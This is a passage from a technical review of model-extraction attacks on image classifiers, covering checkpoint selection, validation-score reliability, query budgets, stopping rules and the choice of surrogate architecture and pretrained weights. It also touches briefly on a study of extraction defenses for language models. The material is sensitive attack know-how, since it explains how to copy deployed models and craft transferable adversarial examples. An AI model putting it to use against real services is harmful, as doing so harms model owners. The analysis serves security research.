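The run ends after epoch 9, and the attacker keeps the weights from epoch 6. The rise at epoch 9 doesn't reset the count, because 0.68 is below the best score of 0.69. With a patience of 2, the run would have ended after epoch 5, and the attacker would have kept the weights from epoch 3, which scored 0.66. With a patience of 5, training would have reached a score of 0.71 at epoch 11.

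When early stopping ends a run, the final weights come one full patience period after the best ones. In ActiveThief that is 100 epochs, so keeping the final weights would make little sense. Because the attacker returns to the best checkpoint, a longer patience can't lower the best validation score, though it does take more time.

### F1 and skewed labels

For a single class, such as ships, F1 combines precision and recall. Precision *P* is the share of the surrogate's "ship" answers that match the label, and recall *R* is the share of images labelled "ship" that the surrogate finds. Let TP be the number of ships that the surrogate calls ships, FP the number of other images that it calls ships, and FN the number of ships that it misses. Then

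$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

With several classes, F1 can be averaged in three common ways. The macro average is the plain mean of the classes' F1 scores, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The weighted average weights each class's score by that class's share of the labels. The micro average applies the F1 formula to the total TP, FP and FN over all classes. It equals accuracy when every image has one label and gets one answer.

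The choice matters when the target gives some labels much more often than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target labels 90 of 100 validation images "frog" and 10 "ship", and that the attacker is choosing between two checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Frogs matched | Ships matched | Accuracy | F1, frog | F1, ship | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 40 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.947 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.853 |
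| Epoch 70 | 80 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 88% | 0.930 | 0.571 | 0.751 | 0.894 |

An attacker who selects on accuracy would keep the surrogate from epoch 40, which never predicts "ship". Macro and weighted F1 are both higher at epoch 70, which is probably the better choice if the final test set has equal numbers of each class, as CIFAR-10's does.

Real labels can be far more skewed than this. When Pal and colleagues sent random noise to their CIFAR-10 target, it labelled 98.43% of the images as frogs. A surrogate that always predicted "frog" would match 98.43% of those labels, but its macro F1 over the ten classes would be about 0.10. Labels for photographs should be less skewed, though still uneven. Jindal and colleagues found that their bird-species target predicted some species more often than others when queried with ImageNet photographs.

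Macro F1 has a drawback too, because it depends heavily on the few validation images in rare classes. If a traffic-sign classifier gives one label to 5 validation images and another to 500, one changed prediction by the surrogate moves recall by 20 percentage points for the rare sign and by 0.2 for the common one. The score can therefore jump between epochs even when the surrogate's quality has barely changed.

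Neither version of Pal and colleagues' paper specifies which average they used for F1. Pal, Gupta and colleagues' *Supplementary material for ActiveThief* lists the number of classes in each dataset but doesn't show which average was used. If it was the micro average, F1 was the same as accuracy and had no advantage over it with skewed labels.

### What the validation score measures

Since the validation labels come from the target, the score measures agreement with the target, not accuracy. If the target labels a photograph of a teapot as a ship, a checkpoint that also predicts "ship" is scored as correct. This suits an attacker who wants to reproduce the target's mistakes. An attacker who wants an accurate model would rather select on true labels but rarely has any. The score is also computed only on the kind of images the attacker has, which may look nothing like the ones the target normally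 receives.

Pal and colleagues used F1 throughout. F1 depends only on the top class, even if the attacker trains on soft labels, so two checkpoints with the same top answers get the same F1, although one may match the target's second- and third-highest probabilities much better. The loss on the target's soft labels might be a better criterion for an attacker who wants transferable adversarial examples.

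### The best of many noisy scores

A validation score is estimated from a limited number of images, so some checkpoints score too high by chance and others too low. The attacker picks the checkpoint with the highest score, which favours those that scored too high. The selected checkpoint's score is therefore an overestimate on average, even if each score is unbiased on its own.

Imagine 100 checkpoints that all agree with the target on exactly 75% of the images the attacker could draw. With 4,000 validation images, each score has a standard error of

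$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{4000}} \approx 0.0068$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 100 scores would exceed the true value by about 2.5 standard errors on average, or 1.7 points. The attacker would see a best score of 76.7% and think that selection had found something, although all the checkpoints were equally good.

In practice the errors are far from independent. The attacker tests every checkpoint on the same images, and neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so they tend to get the same images wrong. If any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected excess of the best of *K* scores is roughly

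$$\sigma \sqrt{1 - \rho}\; c_K$$

where $c_K$ is the average highest value among *K* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With a correlation of 0.9, the excess for 100 checkpoints shrinks from 1.7 points to about 0.5. That is small, but some published differences between attacks are no larger.

This optimism doesn't inflate Pal and colleagues' published agreement, because they measure it on the target's test split, which isn't used to choose the checkpoint. But it would mislead an attacker who took the winning validation score as an estimate of the surrogate's quality. To get an unbiased estimate, the attacker would have to query the target on a second set of images and use those labels only once, at the end.

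Published figures can be optimistic when researchers select checkpoints on test data. In Orekondy and colleagues' setup, the target's owner keeps the version with the highest test accuracy, which slightly inflates the target's reported accuracy and makes surrogates look a little worse by comparison. Jindal and colleagues select on validation accuracy, because a real attacker seldom has the target's test set. But when they compare their five surrogates individually, they list each one's maximum accuracy and agreement, apparently the highest test scores over ten rounds. One reached 87.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, against 83.06% for the majority vote of all five. Selection alone probably doesn't explain this 4.5-point gap, though the true gap may be smaller.

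### What other attacks report

Other attacks end training in very different ways, and some descriptions are too vague to reproduce. For example, *Black-Box Ripper* (2020) presents an attack that uses artificial images and compares it with a rerun of Orekondy and colleagues' attack, in which the surrogate trained until "complete convergence" with as many queries as that took. In the rerun, training and querying therefore stopped at the same point, and the older attack had no query limit.

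*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) covers targets that return both a label and a counterfactual, a similar input that would have received a different label. Its surrogates either copy the target's hyperparameters or use the defaults of the Python library scikit-learn. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks on language models, each with a fixed training length.

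| Attack | Reported practice |
|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 10 epochs in every round |
| Orekondy and colleagues' attack, rerun by Atli and colleagues | 100 epochs |
| Orekondy and colleagues' attack, rerun in *Black-Box Ripper* | until "complete convergence" |
| Pal and colleagues | early stopping, at most 1,000 epochs; best validation F1 |
| Jindal and colleagues | 200 epochs, no early stopping mentioned; best validation accuracy |
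| *From Counterfactuals to Trees* | library defaults, unless the surrogate copies the target's settings |
| Liu and colleagues | one or two epochs for five attacks, one "period" for the sixth; final checkpoint |

Library defaults can include a stopping rule that the reader never sees. By default, scikit-learn trains a neural network classifier for at most 200 epochs and stops sooner if the training loss hasn't improved by at least 0.0001 for ten epochs. This form of patience uses the training data, so it detects when the network has nearly stopped learning but can't detect overfitting, during which the training loss usually continues to fall.

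The learning rate also affects how much the choice of checkpoint matters. Jindal and colleagues divide theirs by ten every 30 epochs, so by epoch 90 it is a thousandth of its starting value and the weights hardly move. Most of the later checkpoints should be nearly identical, so it makes little difference which one the attacker keeps. ActiveThief uses Adam with a constant base learning rate, so the weights can keep moving and the scores can fluctuate until the end of the run, which makes the choice of checkpoint matter more. Early stopping is also riskier with a falling learning rate, because scores often jump just after the rate drops, and a patience of 20 epochs could end the run before the next drop.

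Liu and colleagues keep the final checkpoint of every attack instead of using held-out results to select one. This avoids the optimistic bias of picking the best score and requires no validation labels, but a fixed number of epochs gives some surrogates very little training. SeqKD, the simplest of the six attacks, fine-tunes the surrogate on the target's answers for one epoch and updates the weights once per 32 answers. On a single processor, that makes 32 updates with the usual 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues also run it with 100 and 10,000 queries, which gives 4 and 313 updates, so an improvement with a larger budget could come from the extra answers or from longer training. Model Leeching, another of the attacks, trains for two epochs and updates after every 16 answers, which makes about 125 updates from 1,000 queries, and its learning rate is ten times as high. Liu and colleagues deliberately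 preserve each attack's own training procedure, so their ranking reflects differences in training as well as in querying.

### When to stop querying

ActiveThief stops querying after a set number of rounds, when the budget runs out. Pal and colleagues also tried spreading the same 10,000 queries over 20 rounds instead of 10, which cuts the new queries per round from 700 to 350 and adds ten training runs. Agreement rose by 5.33 points on Fashion-MNIST, 0.94 on MNIST, 0.07 on GTSRB and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that more rounds improve the surrogate, but the gains on GTSRB and CIFAR-10 are too small to mean anything. The later version of the paper leaves out Fashion-MNIST, the only dataset with a large gain.

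An attacker could instead stop once further queries no longer help. ActiveThief's validation split makes this easy to check, because the attacker scores every round's surrogate on the same images and can compare rounds without extra queries. But one bad round is weak evidence that more queries won't help. In Papernot and colleagues' attack with 150 genuine digits, the surrogate's accuracy fell in the fifth round but reached its highest value in the sixth. An attacker who stopped after the fifth round and used the fourth surrogate would have ended with accuracy 0.84 points lower but made half as many queries, because the last round doubled the total.

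Psathas, in *Decreasing Model Stealing Querying for Black Box Adversarial Attacks*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, proposes a stopping rule for ActiveThief that doesn't use validation labels. It depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the surrogate is about an image:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{f}(x)_k \log \hat{f}(x)_k$$

Entropy is zero when the surrogate puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it gives every class the same probability. The attacker stops querying when entropy has changed by no more than a threshold *α* since the previous round:

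$$|H_{i-1} - H_i| \leq \alpha$$

Psathas doesn't specify how to combine the entropies of individual images into one number for round *i*. An average over the images not yet queried would be a natural choice. Suppose this average goes 0.90, 0.62, 0.54, 0.50, 0.49 over five rounds (invented numbers). The attacker stops after the third round with *α* = 0.1, after the fourth with 0.05 and after the fifth with 0.01.

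Psathas tested thresholds of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with five runs for each. Higher thresholds ended the attack after fewer queries and gave slightly lower accuracy. The thesis recommends a value between 0.01 and 0.05, where accuracy stayed close to that of a surrogate trained on all 60,000 available images (98.19% on MNIST and 62.52% on Fashion-MNIST).

The Fashion-MNIST figure of 62.52% is suspiciously low for a surrogate trained on 60,000 genuine images of clothes. Pal and colleagues' surrogate agreed with its target on 81.45% of Fashion-MNIST test images after only 15,000 queries, which used ImageNet photographs instead of clothes, although the targets and scores differ. The surrogate's architecture or training settings probably held it back, in which case more queries would have brought little improvement under any stopping rule. Entropy can level off either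 because the attacker has learned most of what it can from the target's answers or because the surrogate is too badly trained to learn more. An overfitted surrogate can also have low entropy and be wrong. The rule also acts on a single small change, equivalent to a patience of one round.

The attacker in these experiments queried the target with its own training images. Psathas acknowledges that attackers often have few real examples, and that entropy might then never settle enough to meet the stopping condition. In that case, the attack would continue until the query budget ran out.

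## How far the attacker's validation scores can be trusted

An attacker validates a surrogate on their own images, but researchers judge it on the target's test set. If the two kinds of images differ, the validation score may be far from the test score, and the checkpoint with the best validation score may not score best on the test set.

### Errors in both directions

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues compared the two scores in attacks on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. One was a small network called SimpleNet. The other two were ResNet-34s, a standard 34-layer network, one trained from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The surrogates in this comparison were ResNet-18s, the 18-layer version, trained on hard labels.

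The attacker's images came from CIFAR-10 itself, from CINIC-10 (a harder set of photographs in the same ten classes) or from Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text prompts such as "cat photo". The attacker used 5,000 images from each source for validation and up to 45,000 others for training. The final test used CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

When the attacker's images came from CIFAR-10, validation and test scores were very similar. The table shows agreement with the target for the other two sources, after training on 1,000 and on 45,000 images.

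| Attacker's images | Target | Validation, 1,000 | Test, 1,000 | Validation, 45,000 | Test, 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet | 66.28% | 68.76% | 76.02% | 87.83% |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, from scratch | 67.70% | 71.49% | 77.88% | 89.64% |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, pretrained | 72.18% | 73.41% | 83.48% | 91.76% |
| Generated | SimpleNet | 88.66% | 65.86% | 90.80% | 78.78% |
| Generated | ResNet-34, from scratch | 91.22% | 66.32% | 92.94% | 77.28% |
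| Generated | ResNet-34, pretrained | 95.50% | 67.10% | 97.50% | 74.00% |

Validation agreement with SimpleNet was almost 12 points too low with 45,000 CINIC-10 images, while agreement with the pretrained target was 23.5 points too high with generated images. The attacker can't apply a fixed correction, because the error changes with the number of training images. For SimpleNet, the error grew from 2.5 to 11.8 points with CINIC-10 and shrank from 22.8 to 12.0 points with generated images.

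Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that CINIC-10 is more complex than CIFAR-10 and that the generated images are simpler. Another of their results helps to explain why harder images lower agreement. Surrogates copy a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. A SimpleNet surrogate trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images matched 94.83% of the SimpleNet target's correct answers but only 43.57% of its wrong ones. If the target is right on a share *a* of the images, then

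$$\text{Agreement} = 0.9483\,a + 0.4357\,(1 - a)$$

On the test set, where the target is right 91.76% of the time, this gives 90.6%. On harder images that the target classifies correctly only 70% of the time, the same two rates would give 79.5%. In practice the rates would change too, but the target's own mistakes probably account for much of the shortfall on CINIC-10.

The target's labelling mistakes can't account for the error with generated images, because the pretrained target was about as accurate on the generated validation images (96.78%) as on the test photographs (97.14%). The surrogate had learned to recognise generated images, and this carried over only partly to real photographs. Some of the generated images were also very alike. The prompt "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour, so Oliynyk and colleagues listed families of birds instead. New images from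 the same generator are an easy test for a surrogate trained on earlier images from that generator.

### Wrong levels and wrong rankings

A validation score at the wrong level does no harm when the attacker is choosing between checkpoints. If every score is 20 points too high, the best checkpoint still comes first. Let *V(c)* be the validation score of checkpoint *c* and *T(c)* its test score. The attacker keeps the checkpoint $c^*$ with the highest *V*, and the test performance they lose by doing so is

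$$\max_c T(c) - T(c^*)$$

This is zero whenever the checkpoint with the highest validation score also has the highest test score, however far apart the two scores are.

The level does matter for other decisions. An attacker with generated images might think a surrogate is ready to use even though it agrees with the target on only three quarters of real photographs. An attacker who used validation scores to choose between generated images and CINIC-10 would also have picked the worse source in all fifteen comparisons that Oliynyk and colleagues made, across three targets and five training-set sizes. Generated images gave higher validation agreement each time, but CINIC-10 gave higher test agreement.

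Validation scores could also mislead an attacker about when to stop querying. As the number of generated images increased from 1,000 to 45,000, agreement with SimpleNet rose by 2.1 points on the validation set but by 12.9 points on the test set. An attacker watching the validation score would have seen little reason to continue.

Rankings can also be wrong. The table shows the surrogates trained on generated images to imitate the pretrained ResNet-34.

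| Training images | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Validation agreement | Test agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.94% | 66.83% | 95.50% | 67.10% |
| 5,000 | 96.92% | 71.97% | 96.46% | 72.14% |
| 10,000 | 97.38% | 70.46% | 97.10% | 70.63% |
| 20,000 | 97.58% | 69.01% | 97.10% | 69.16% |
| 45,000 | 97.74% | 73.81% | 97.50% | 74.00% |

When the surrogate's training set grew from 10,000 to 20,000 images, validation accuracy rose from 97.38% to 97.58%, while test accuracy fell from 70.46% to 69.01%. An attacker who stopped at 20,000 images and kept the surrogate with the highest validation accuracy would have chosen the one trained on 20,000 images, whose test accuracy was about 3 points lower than that of the surrogate trained on 5,000.

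This is only one case, and validation accuracy rose by just ten images out of 5,000. Oliynyk and colleagues don't mention repeated runs, so the fall in test accuracy may be partly due to chance. When they trained a ResNet-34 surrogate on generated images to imitate the same target, its test agreement rose at every step, from 66.48% to 76.38%. The fall may therefore have more to do with the ResNet-18 runs than with the extra images. Whatever the cause, the attacker could not have detected the fall from the validation scores.

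Agreement was a much better guide than accuracy. Validation agreement ranked the five training-set sizes in the same order as test agreement in five of the six combinations of target and image source. Validation accuracy matched the order of test accuracy in only one combination, CINIC-10 with the pretrained target.

The results for the generated images labelled by SimpleNet suggest a reason. SimpleNet was right on 88.46% of the validation images, while its surrogates were right on 93% to 94%. As a surrogate gets closer to the target, it also picks up the target's mistakes on these images, which lowers its validation accuracy. An attacker who already knows the true labels, for example because they wrote the prompts, can save queries by scoring against them, but in these experiments doing so made the rankings much less reliable.

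### Ranking checkpoints from the same run

The surrogates in this comparison came from separate training runs with different amounts of data. The extraction literature doesn't seem to contain a direct test of how well validation scores rank checkpoints from a single run. Such checkpoints share much of the noise in their scores, which makes them easier to rank, but the true differences between them are usually small.

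Generated images may be especially bad for telling checkpoints apart, because nearly every surrogate scores well on them. Going from 1,000 to 45,000 images raised validation agreement with SimpleNet by only about 5 standard errors of a single score, compared with about 15 standard errors (9.7 points) on CINIC-10. Harder validation images could therefore be more useful for choosing checkpoints, even when they make the surrogate look worse than it is.

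Jindal and colleagues selected each surrogate's checkpoint by its validation score on ImageNet photographs, which may have ranked some checkpoints wrongly. Some surrogates' test accuracy fell between rounds even though they had more labels, and AlexNet's accuracy had sudden spikes on CIFAR-10. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the queried images weren't equally informative for all five surrogates. Selecting checkpoints that suited ImageNet photographs but not CIFAR-10 would produce the same pattern. Publishing the validation scores next to the test scores would help to tell the two explanations apart.

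A researcher could easily test the validation scores directly by saving the checkpoints from one run, scoring each on the attacker's validation split and on images like the target's training data, and calculating how much performance the attacker loses by using the validation split to choose a checkpoint. Repeating the test with several random seeds would show whether any ranking errors are consistent or due to chance. Researchers usually train the target too, so they can hold out some of its training images for this test. This keeps the official test set whole, which *I Stolenly Swear* (Oliynyk et al.) recommends because results on only part of it are harder to compare with earlier work.

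The test would be most useful for attacks that query a CIFAR-10 classifier with unrelated photographs, such as those by Pal and colleagues and by Jindal and colleagues. CINIC-10 and the generated images at least show the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and Oliynyk and colleagues caution that their conclusions about data complexity need further study for unrelated images.

### What validation labels cost

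Validation labels use up queries, and Oliynyk and colleagues recommend in *I Stolenly Swear* counting these queries in the budget, as Jindal and colleagues and Pal and colleagues do. *Attackers Can Do Better* excludes its 5,000 validation labels from its stated budgets, which matters little at 45,000 queries but a lot at 1,000.

Leaving validation labels out of the query count also affects comparisons with other attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 74.20% agreement with a stated budget of 5,000 generated images, and they note that this beats earlier attacks that sent about 8,000 unrelated photographs. Their attack may still be better, but it needs 10,000 queries once the validation labels are counted, which is more than the earlier attacks used. Their 78.55% agreement with 10,000 generated images likewise required 15,000 labels, while Pal and colleagues reached 77.29% with 10,000 labels,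 including those used for validation.

Real services may not allow enough queries for a useful validation split. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey in which some deployed models accepted fewer than 1,000 queries, and some fewer than 100. The table shows the standard error of a validation score when the attacker uses 20% of the queries for validation and the true agreement is 75%.

| Query budget | Validation images | Standard error |
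|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 9.7 points |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 point |
| 30,000 | 6,000 | 0.6 points |

With 100 queries, the attacker could barely tell a good surrogate from a mediocre one. Cross-validation on the starting samples would make better use of so few labels, but it has the same problem if those samples differ from the target's usual images.

A small set of real examples of the kind the target handles could reveal whether the validation scores are far too high or too low overall. With 500 examples, a measured agreement of 75% would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. That is precise enough to detect a validation score that is 23 points too high, but not to choose between checkpoints one point apart.

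### Choosing checkpoints on the target's test set

Unlike a real attacker, a researcher has the target's test set. They could score every checkpoint on it and report the highest result, but this would make the attack look better than it is.

Picking the best of many noisy test scores inflates the result only slightly when the test set is large. But a researcher who selects on the test set also avoids ranking errors that a real attacker would make, and this can inflate the result much more. In the example with the pretrained target, selecting on test accuracy among the surrogates trained on up to 20,000 images would have raised the reported figure from 69.01% to 71.97%. Selecting on the test set could also distort comparisons between attacks. An attacker with images from the target's own distribution loses little by selecting on validation data, so they would gain only slightly from using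 the test set, while an attacker who uses generated or unrelated images could gain much more.

Many papers don't describe how the researchers chose the checkpoint, so it's hard to know how often they use the test set to do so. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, train their surrogate until the query budget runs out or "until the accuracy saturates", but they don't specify which data they measure that accuracy on. If it was the test set, they chose the stopping point using information that an attacker wouldn't have.

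Test data can also influence a result through the choice of settings. In *DisGUIDE*, Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023) trained two surrogates on generated images and reported their combined accuracy at the end of the query budget, averaged over five runs. Reporting the final accuracy avoids picking a favourable checkpoint, but they used test accuracy to decide how many batches of earlier queries to train on again after each new batch. Five batches gave the highest accuracy, 93.74%, but they chose three, which scored 0.38 points lower and saved almost four hours. Any inflation from this choice should be small, since they did not choose the highest-scoring setting.

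Rosenthal and colleagues also measured how many queries their surrogates needed to reach the accuracy that earlier papers had reported. The surrogates needed 3.13 million queries on average to match the 88.10% that an earlier attack had reached with 20 million. A real attacker couldn't stop at that point, because identifying it requires the test set. The comparison also favours the newer attack somewhat, since a fluctuating score can reach a threshold well before it stays above it, but this is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

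## Architecture and starting weights

Before the first weight update, the attacker has to choose the surrogate's architecture and its starting weights. Neither choice normally costs any queries.

### Smaller and larger surrogates

If the attacker knows the target's architecture, the obvious choice is to use it for the surrogate too. Pal and colleagues assumed this knowledge in their main experiments, since other attacks can reveal the architecture. They also trained targets and surrogates of three sizes in every combination. The small network has two blocks of convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image), the medium one has three and the large one has four. Each surrogate learned from 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the agreement between each surrogate and its target, with the best surrogate for each target in bold.

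| Dataset | Target | Small surrogate | Medium surrogate | Large surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small | **98.73%** | 98.15% | 97.63% |
| MNIST | medium | 97.21% | **98.81%** | 98.10% |
| MNIST | large | 96.75% | 98.05% | **98.36%** |
| Fashion-MNIST | small | **87.15%** | 80.15% | 75.26% |
| Fashion-MNIST | medium | 81.50% | **84.17%** | 79.88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | large | 79.83% | 73.35% | **84.01%** |
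| CIFAR-10 | small | **78.34%** | 76.83% | 74.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | medium | 80.66% | 81.57% | **81.80%** |
| CIFAR-10 | large | 74.34% | **79.17%** | 78.82% |
| GTSRB | small | **95.02%** | 92.30% | 86.88% |
| GTSRB | medium | 90.08% | **91.42%** | 91.28% |
| GTSRB | large | 80.95% | **86.50%** | 84.69% |

The surrogate that was the same size as the target was best in nine of the twelve rows and never more than 1.8 points behind. Pal and colleagues think that a smaller surrogate can't fit the target's answers, while a larger one overfits them. This doesn't explain the result for the large Fashion-MNIST target, where the medium surrogate did worse than both the small and the large one. A bad training run is a more likely cause, so gaps of a few points elsewhere in the table may not mean much either.

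Juuti and colleagues ran a similar experiment on MNIST using five architectures with one to five layers. They trained every surrogate with the target's settings, used seven rounds of doubling and repeated each attack ten times. Surrogates with at least as many layers as the target almost always agreed well with it. Those with fewer layers did worse, and some ended the attack with lower agreement than they had before the synthetic queries. Juuti and colleagues cite a learning theory result showing that an overly simple network can't perfectly reproduce a complex one.

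The two experiments gave different results on whether a larger surrogate does harm, but the difference is small on MNIST, the dataset they share. Pal and colleagues lost at most 1.1 points there by choosing too large a surrogate.

Transferability was much more sensitive to the architecture. The table shows its relative change when Juuti and colleagues replaced the matching surrogate with one that had a different architecture. A change of −50% would mean that half as many adversarial examples fooled the target.

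| Layers in target | Transferability, matching surrogate | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | | −0.7% | −34.8% | −46.7% | −38.4% |
| 2 | 64.6% | −70.0% | | −73.5% | −75.5% | −61.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | −85.2% | −84.9% | | −49.4% | −52.9% |
| 4 | 36.3% | −72.2% | −58.1% | −24.8% | | −0.3% |
| 5 | 15.5% | −67.7% | −67.1% | −29.7% | +8.4% | |

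Seventeen of the twenty mismatches reduced transferability by about a quarter or more. Two of the three exceptions pair the four-layer and five-layer networks, which differ by one convolutional layer and have almost the same number of weights. A larger surrogate can evidently classify ordinary digits as the target does but have different class boundaries. An attacker who wants adversarial examples therefore has more reason to find out the target's architecture than one who only wants to copy its predictions.

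### Matching the target or matching the data

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues instead propose choosing an architecture that suits the attacker's own data, because the target's owner may have picked a much larger network than the task needs. Large or difficult datasets justify a larger surrogate.

Their main evidence is a comparison between ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34 as surrogates, both pretrained on ImageNet. Three targets and three image sources give nine comparisons at each query budget. The table summarises the surrogates' agreement scores.

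| Training queries | Comparisons in which ResNet-18 did better | Average lead of ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 of 9 | +0.9 points |
| 5,000 | 7 of 9 | +0.8 points |
| 10,000 | 4 of 9 | −0.6 points |
| 20,000 | 2 of 9 | −1.1 points |
| 45,000 | 0 of 9 | −1.0 points |

The shift towards the larger network is too consistent to be due to chance, although the average differences are only about one percentage point. Copying the target's architecture sometimes lowered agreement. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images labelled by a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the ResNet-34 surrogate reached 78.74% agreement and the ResNet-18 reached 82.50%.

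The difficulty of the data seems to matter too, but the evidence is weaker. ResNet-18 did better in 8 of 15 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and in only 4 of 15 on the harder CINIC-10, as the rule predicts. The rule also predicts that ResNet-18 would do better more often on the simpler generated images than on CIFAR-10, but it again did better in 8 of 15.

These results don't refute the older rule of matching the target, because ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are too closely related to be a serious mismatch. In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues ran three existing attacks with both mild and larger mismatches. Copying a ResNet-18 with a slightly deeper ResNet changed agreement by less than half a point. Copying LeNet-5, a small classic network, with a five-layer network of a different design lowered agreement on Fashion-MNIST by 2.5 to 17 points.

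Pal and colleagues' grid is a better test of the two rules because all the surrogates for a dataset were trained on the same photographs. If only the attacker's data mattered, one size of surrogate should do best against all three targets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the best size was different for each target. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the medium surrogate was best, or within 0.3 points of the best, against both the medium and the large target. So matching the target works better on the first two datasets, and the results on the other two are unclear.

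The two groups may have reached different conclusions because they used different kinds of query images. A clothing classifier's answers to unrelated photographs depend on its peculiarities, which a network with the same architecture may be more likely to share. Oliynyk and colleagues sent images of the ten classes that the target knows. The target labels most of these correctly, so the surrogate mainly has to learn the task. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by repeating Pal and colleagues' grid with images from the target's own domain. Until then, an attacker who knows the target's family of architectures could reasonably use a smaller model from that family when they have only a few thousand labels.

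Oliynyk and colleagues suggest checking whether an architecture suits the task by training it on the target's original data with the true labels. Researchers can do this, but most attackers don't have that data and would have to compare architectures on their own validation split, which may give the wrong ranking.

Published attacks cover a narrow range of architectures. In *I Stolenly Swear*, Oliynyk and colleagues found that 22 of 47 papers used a ResNet-18 surrogate and 20 used a ResNet-34 target. None of the papers attacked a vision transformer, a more recent kind of image classifier.

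### Random and pretrained starting weights

A common method for training from scratch, He initialisation, draws random starting weights with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$, where *d* is the number of inputs to each unit. This keeps signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer.

An attacker can instead start from a pretrained network, usually one trained on ImageNet, and replace its last layer with one for the target's classes. The network's early layers can already detect edges and textures, so the attacker needs fewer labels to teach it the new task.

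Pretraining should therefore help most when queries are scarce. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a SimpleNet surrogate trained from scratch on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images agreed with the SimpleNet target on 50.39% of test images, while a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 81.31%. With 45,000 images, the figures were 90.61% and 91.71%. However, every SimpleNet surrogate in the study started from random weights and every ResNet surrogate from ImageNet weights, so some of the 31-point gap at 1,000 images may be due to architecture. Training a ResNet-18 from scratch on the same labels would separate the two effects without any new queries.

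The same problem complicates one of the study's results about starting weights. SimpleNet surrogates trained on 45,000 generated images reached about 68% agreement with the two targets trained from scratch, but only 51% with the pretrained ResNet-34. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers should train the surrogate from scratch if the target was trained that way, and from pretrained weights if the target was pretrained. The table compares agreement for SimpleNet and ResNet-18 surrogates, each trained on 45,000 images.

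| Attacker's images | Surrogate | Target: SimpleNet, from scratch | Target: ResNet-34, from scratch | Target: ResNet-34, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimpleNet, from scratch | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, pretrained | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet, from scratch | 86.38% | 85.98% | 81.73% |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-18, pretrained | 87.83% | 89.64% | 91.76% |
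| Generated | SimpleNet, from scratch | 68.35% | 68.34% | 51.01% |
| Generated | ResNet-18, pretrained | 78.78% | 77.28% | 74.00% |

The last two columns are the most informative because those targets have the same architecture. SimpleNet's agreement was lower with the pretrained target than with the one trained from scratch, by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, 4.3 on CINIC-10 and 17.3 on generated images. The pretrained ResNet-18's agreement was about 2 points higher with the pretrained target on both sets of photographs, which supports the idea that a surrogate does better when its target had a similar start. But on generated images ResNet-18 also lost 3.3 points, so part of SimpleNet's 17.3-point drop probably has another cause. The pretrained target's outputs on those images may be less useful for training any surrogate.

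These figures don't support the advice to copy the target's training, because the pretrained ResNet-18 did better than SimpleNet against every target, including the two trained from scratch. An attacker can choose the surrogate but not the target, so what matters is which surrogate does better against a given target. Pretrained weights look like the better choice however the owner trained the target, unless ResNet-18's architecture accounts for its whole advantage.

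### Pretraining and the target's mistakes

Pretraining is less helpful to an attacker who wants to reproduce the target's mistakes, because a pretrained surrogate can correct many of them and become more accurate than the target. After training on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images labelled by the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a pretrained ResNet-34 surrogate classified 96.67% of test images correctly, compared with 93.61% for the target.

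Oliynyk and colleagues' scores make it possible to calculate how many of each target's mistakes a surrogate reproduced:

| Surrogate | Target: SimpleNet, from scratch | Target: ResNet-34, from scratch | Target: ResNet-34, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 43.6% | 48.0% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 19.4% | 21.1% | 51.4% |

The ResNet-34 surrogate reproduced about half of the pretrained ResNet-34 target's mistakes, but only a fifth of those made by the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch. SimpleNet reproduced more than twice as many of the scratch-trained target's mistakes as the ResNet-34 surrogate did, despite having a different architecture from that target. This may be partly because SimpleNet is less accurate, since a surrogate that makes more mistakes has more chances to match the target's. The ResNet-34 surrogate still agreed with the target more often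 overall (93.50% against 91.41%), because the target's correct answers far outnumber its mistakes.

### When the pretraining data overlap the target's

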